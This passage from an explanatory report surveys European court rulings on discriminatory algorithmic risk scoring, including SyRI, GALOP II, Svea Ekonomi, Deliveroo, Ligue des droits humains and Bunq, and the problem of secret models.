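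Some critics would have opposed the algorithm even if it had passed every test. The city's Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people on benefits, argued in 2022 that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Neither objection can be resolved by comparing error rates, because both are about what the city should be looking for.

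### European courts on discriminatory sorting

Amsterdam gave journalists its code and ran tests for them, but courts have often had to judge systems they knew much less about. The Dutch government used its SyRI fraud detection system only in neighbourhoods with many poor and vulnerable residents. In its 2020 judgment, the Hague District Court saw a risk that the system would make connections based on bias, for example against people with an immigrant background. The government kept the risk model secret, so the court could not tell whether that risk had been dealt with. Partly for this reason, the court found that the legislation lacked sufficient safeguards and violated the right to private life.

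Secrecy also affects the officials who use such a system. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, quotes an advisory opinion, cited by the court, warning that the user of a self-learning system does not understand why the system has found a connection. An authority that relies even partly on such a system therefore cannot properly justify its decisions. The same criticism applies to the childcare benefits reviewers, who received high-risk cases without an explanation.

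In a later case, a risk model used in a project called GALOP II selected a man's address for checks on his welfare payments, and officials visited his home. He suspected discrimination. The Dutch Administrative High Court held that it could not rule this out because the authorities had kept secret how the model selected addresses, so it declared the visits unlawful. The ruling helps people in his position, who usually cannot obtain the data needed to prove a pattern of discrimination themselves.

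When the factors in a score are known, courts can apply discrimination law more directly. Finland's equality tribunal found that the lender Svea Ekonomi had directly discriminated against a man on several grounds when it refused him credit without assessing his own finances. The lender's scoring system gave men fewer points than women and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers.

In December 2020, a court in Bologna ruled against Deliveroo, whose algorithm gave riders lower priority for future shifts if they missed a booked session or cancelled it late. This happened regardless of the reason, so riders on strike lost priority just like those who failed to turn up. The court found indirect discrimination against riders who took part in union action. It also noted that the algorithm made no allowance for illness or caring duties. This is the same kind of fault as the missing field for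 hospital stays in the benefits office.

Courts sometimes rely on individual reviewers to prevent discrimination. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the criteria systems use to search airline passenger data for possible suspects must not discriminate, directly or indirectly, on grounds such as ethnic origin or religion. It also required staff to review every match individually, partly to exclude discriminatory results. Such reviews can catch a match that makes no sense, but enforcing the ban on discriminatory criteria also requires comparing many matches.

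In 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down police data analysis laws in Hesse and Hamburg. The court accepted that automation could prevent discrimination in police work but could also amplify it, and it required safeguards against discriminatory effects when police search large amounts of data for statistical connections.

A reviewer's involvement can also make discrimination harder to discover. Bunq, a Dutch bank, blocked a customer's accounts after its monitoring system flagged a payment as suspicious. He asked for his risk profile and the logic of the system. The Hague District Court rejected the request because employees had taken every step after the flag, so there was no automated decision under Article 22. Neither he nor the court raised discrimination, although research has found that such monitoring can exclude innocent customers of certain nationalities or religions.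 Without the risk profile, he had no practical way to find out whether that had happened to him.
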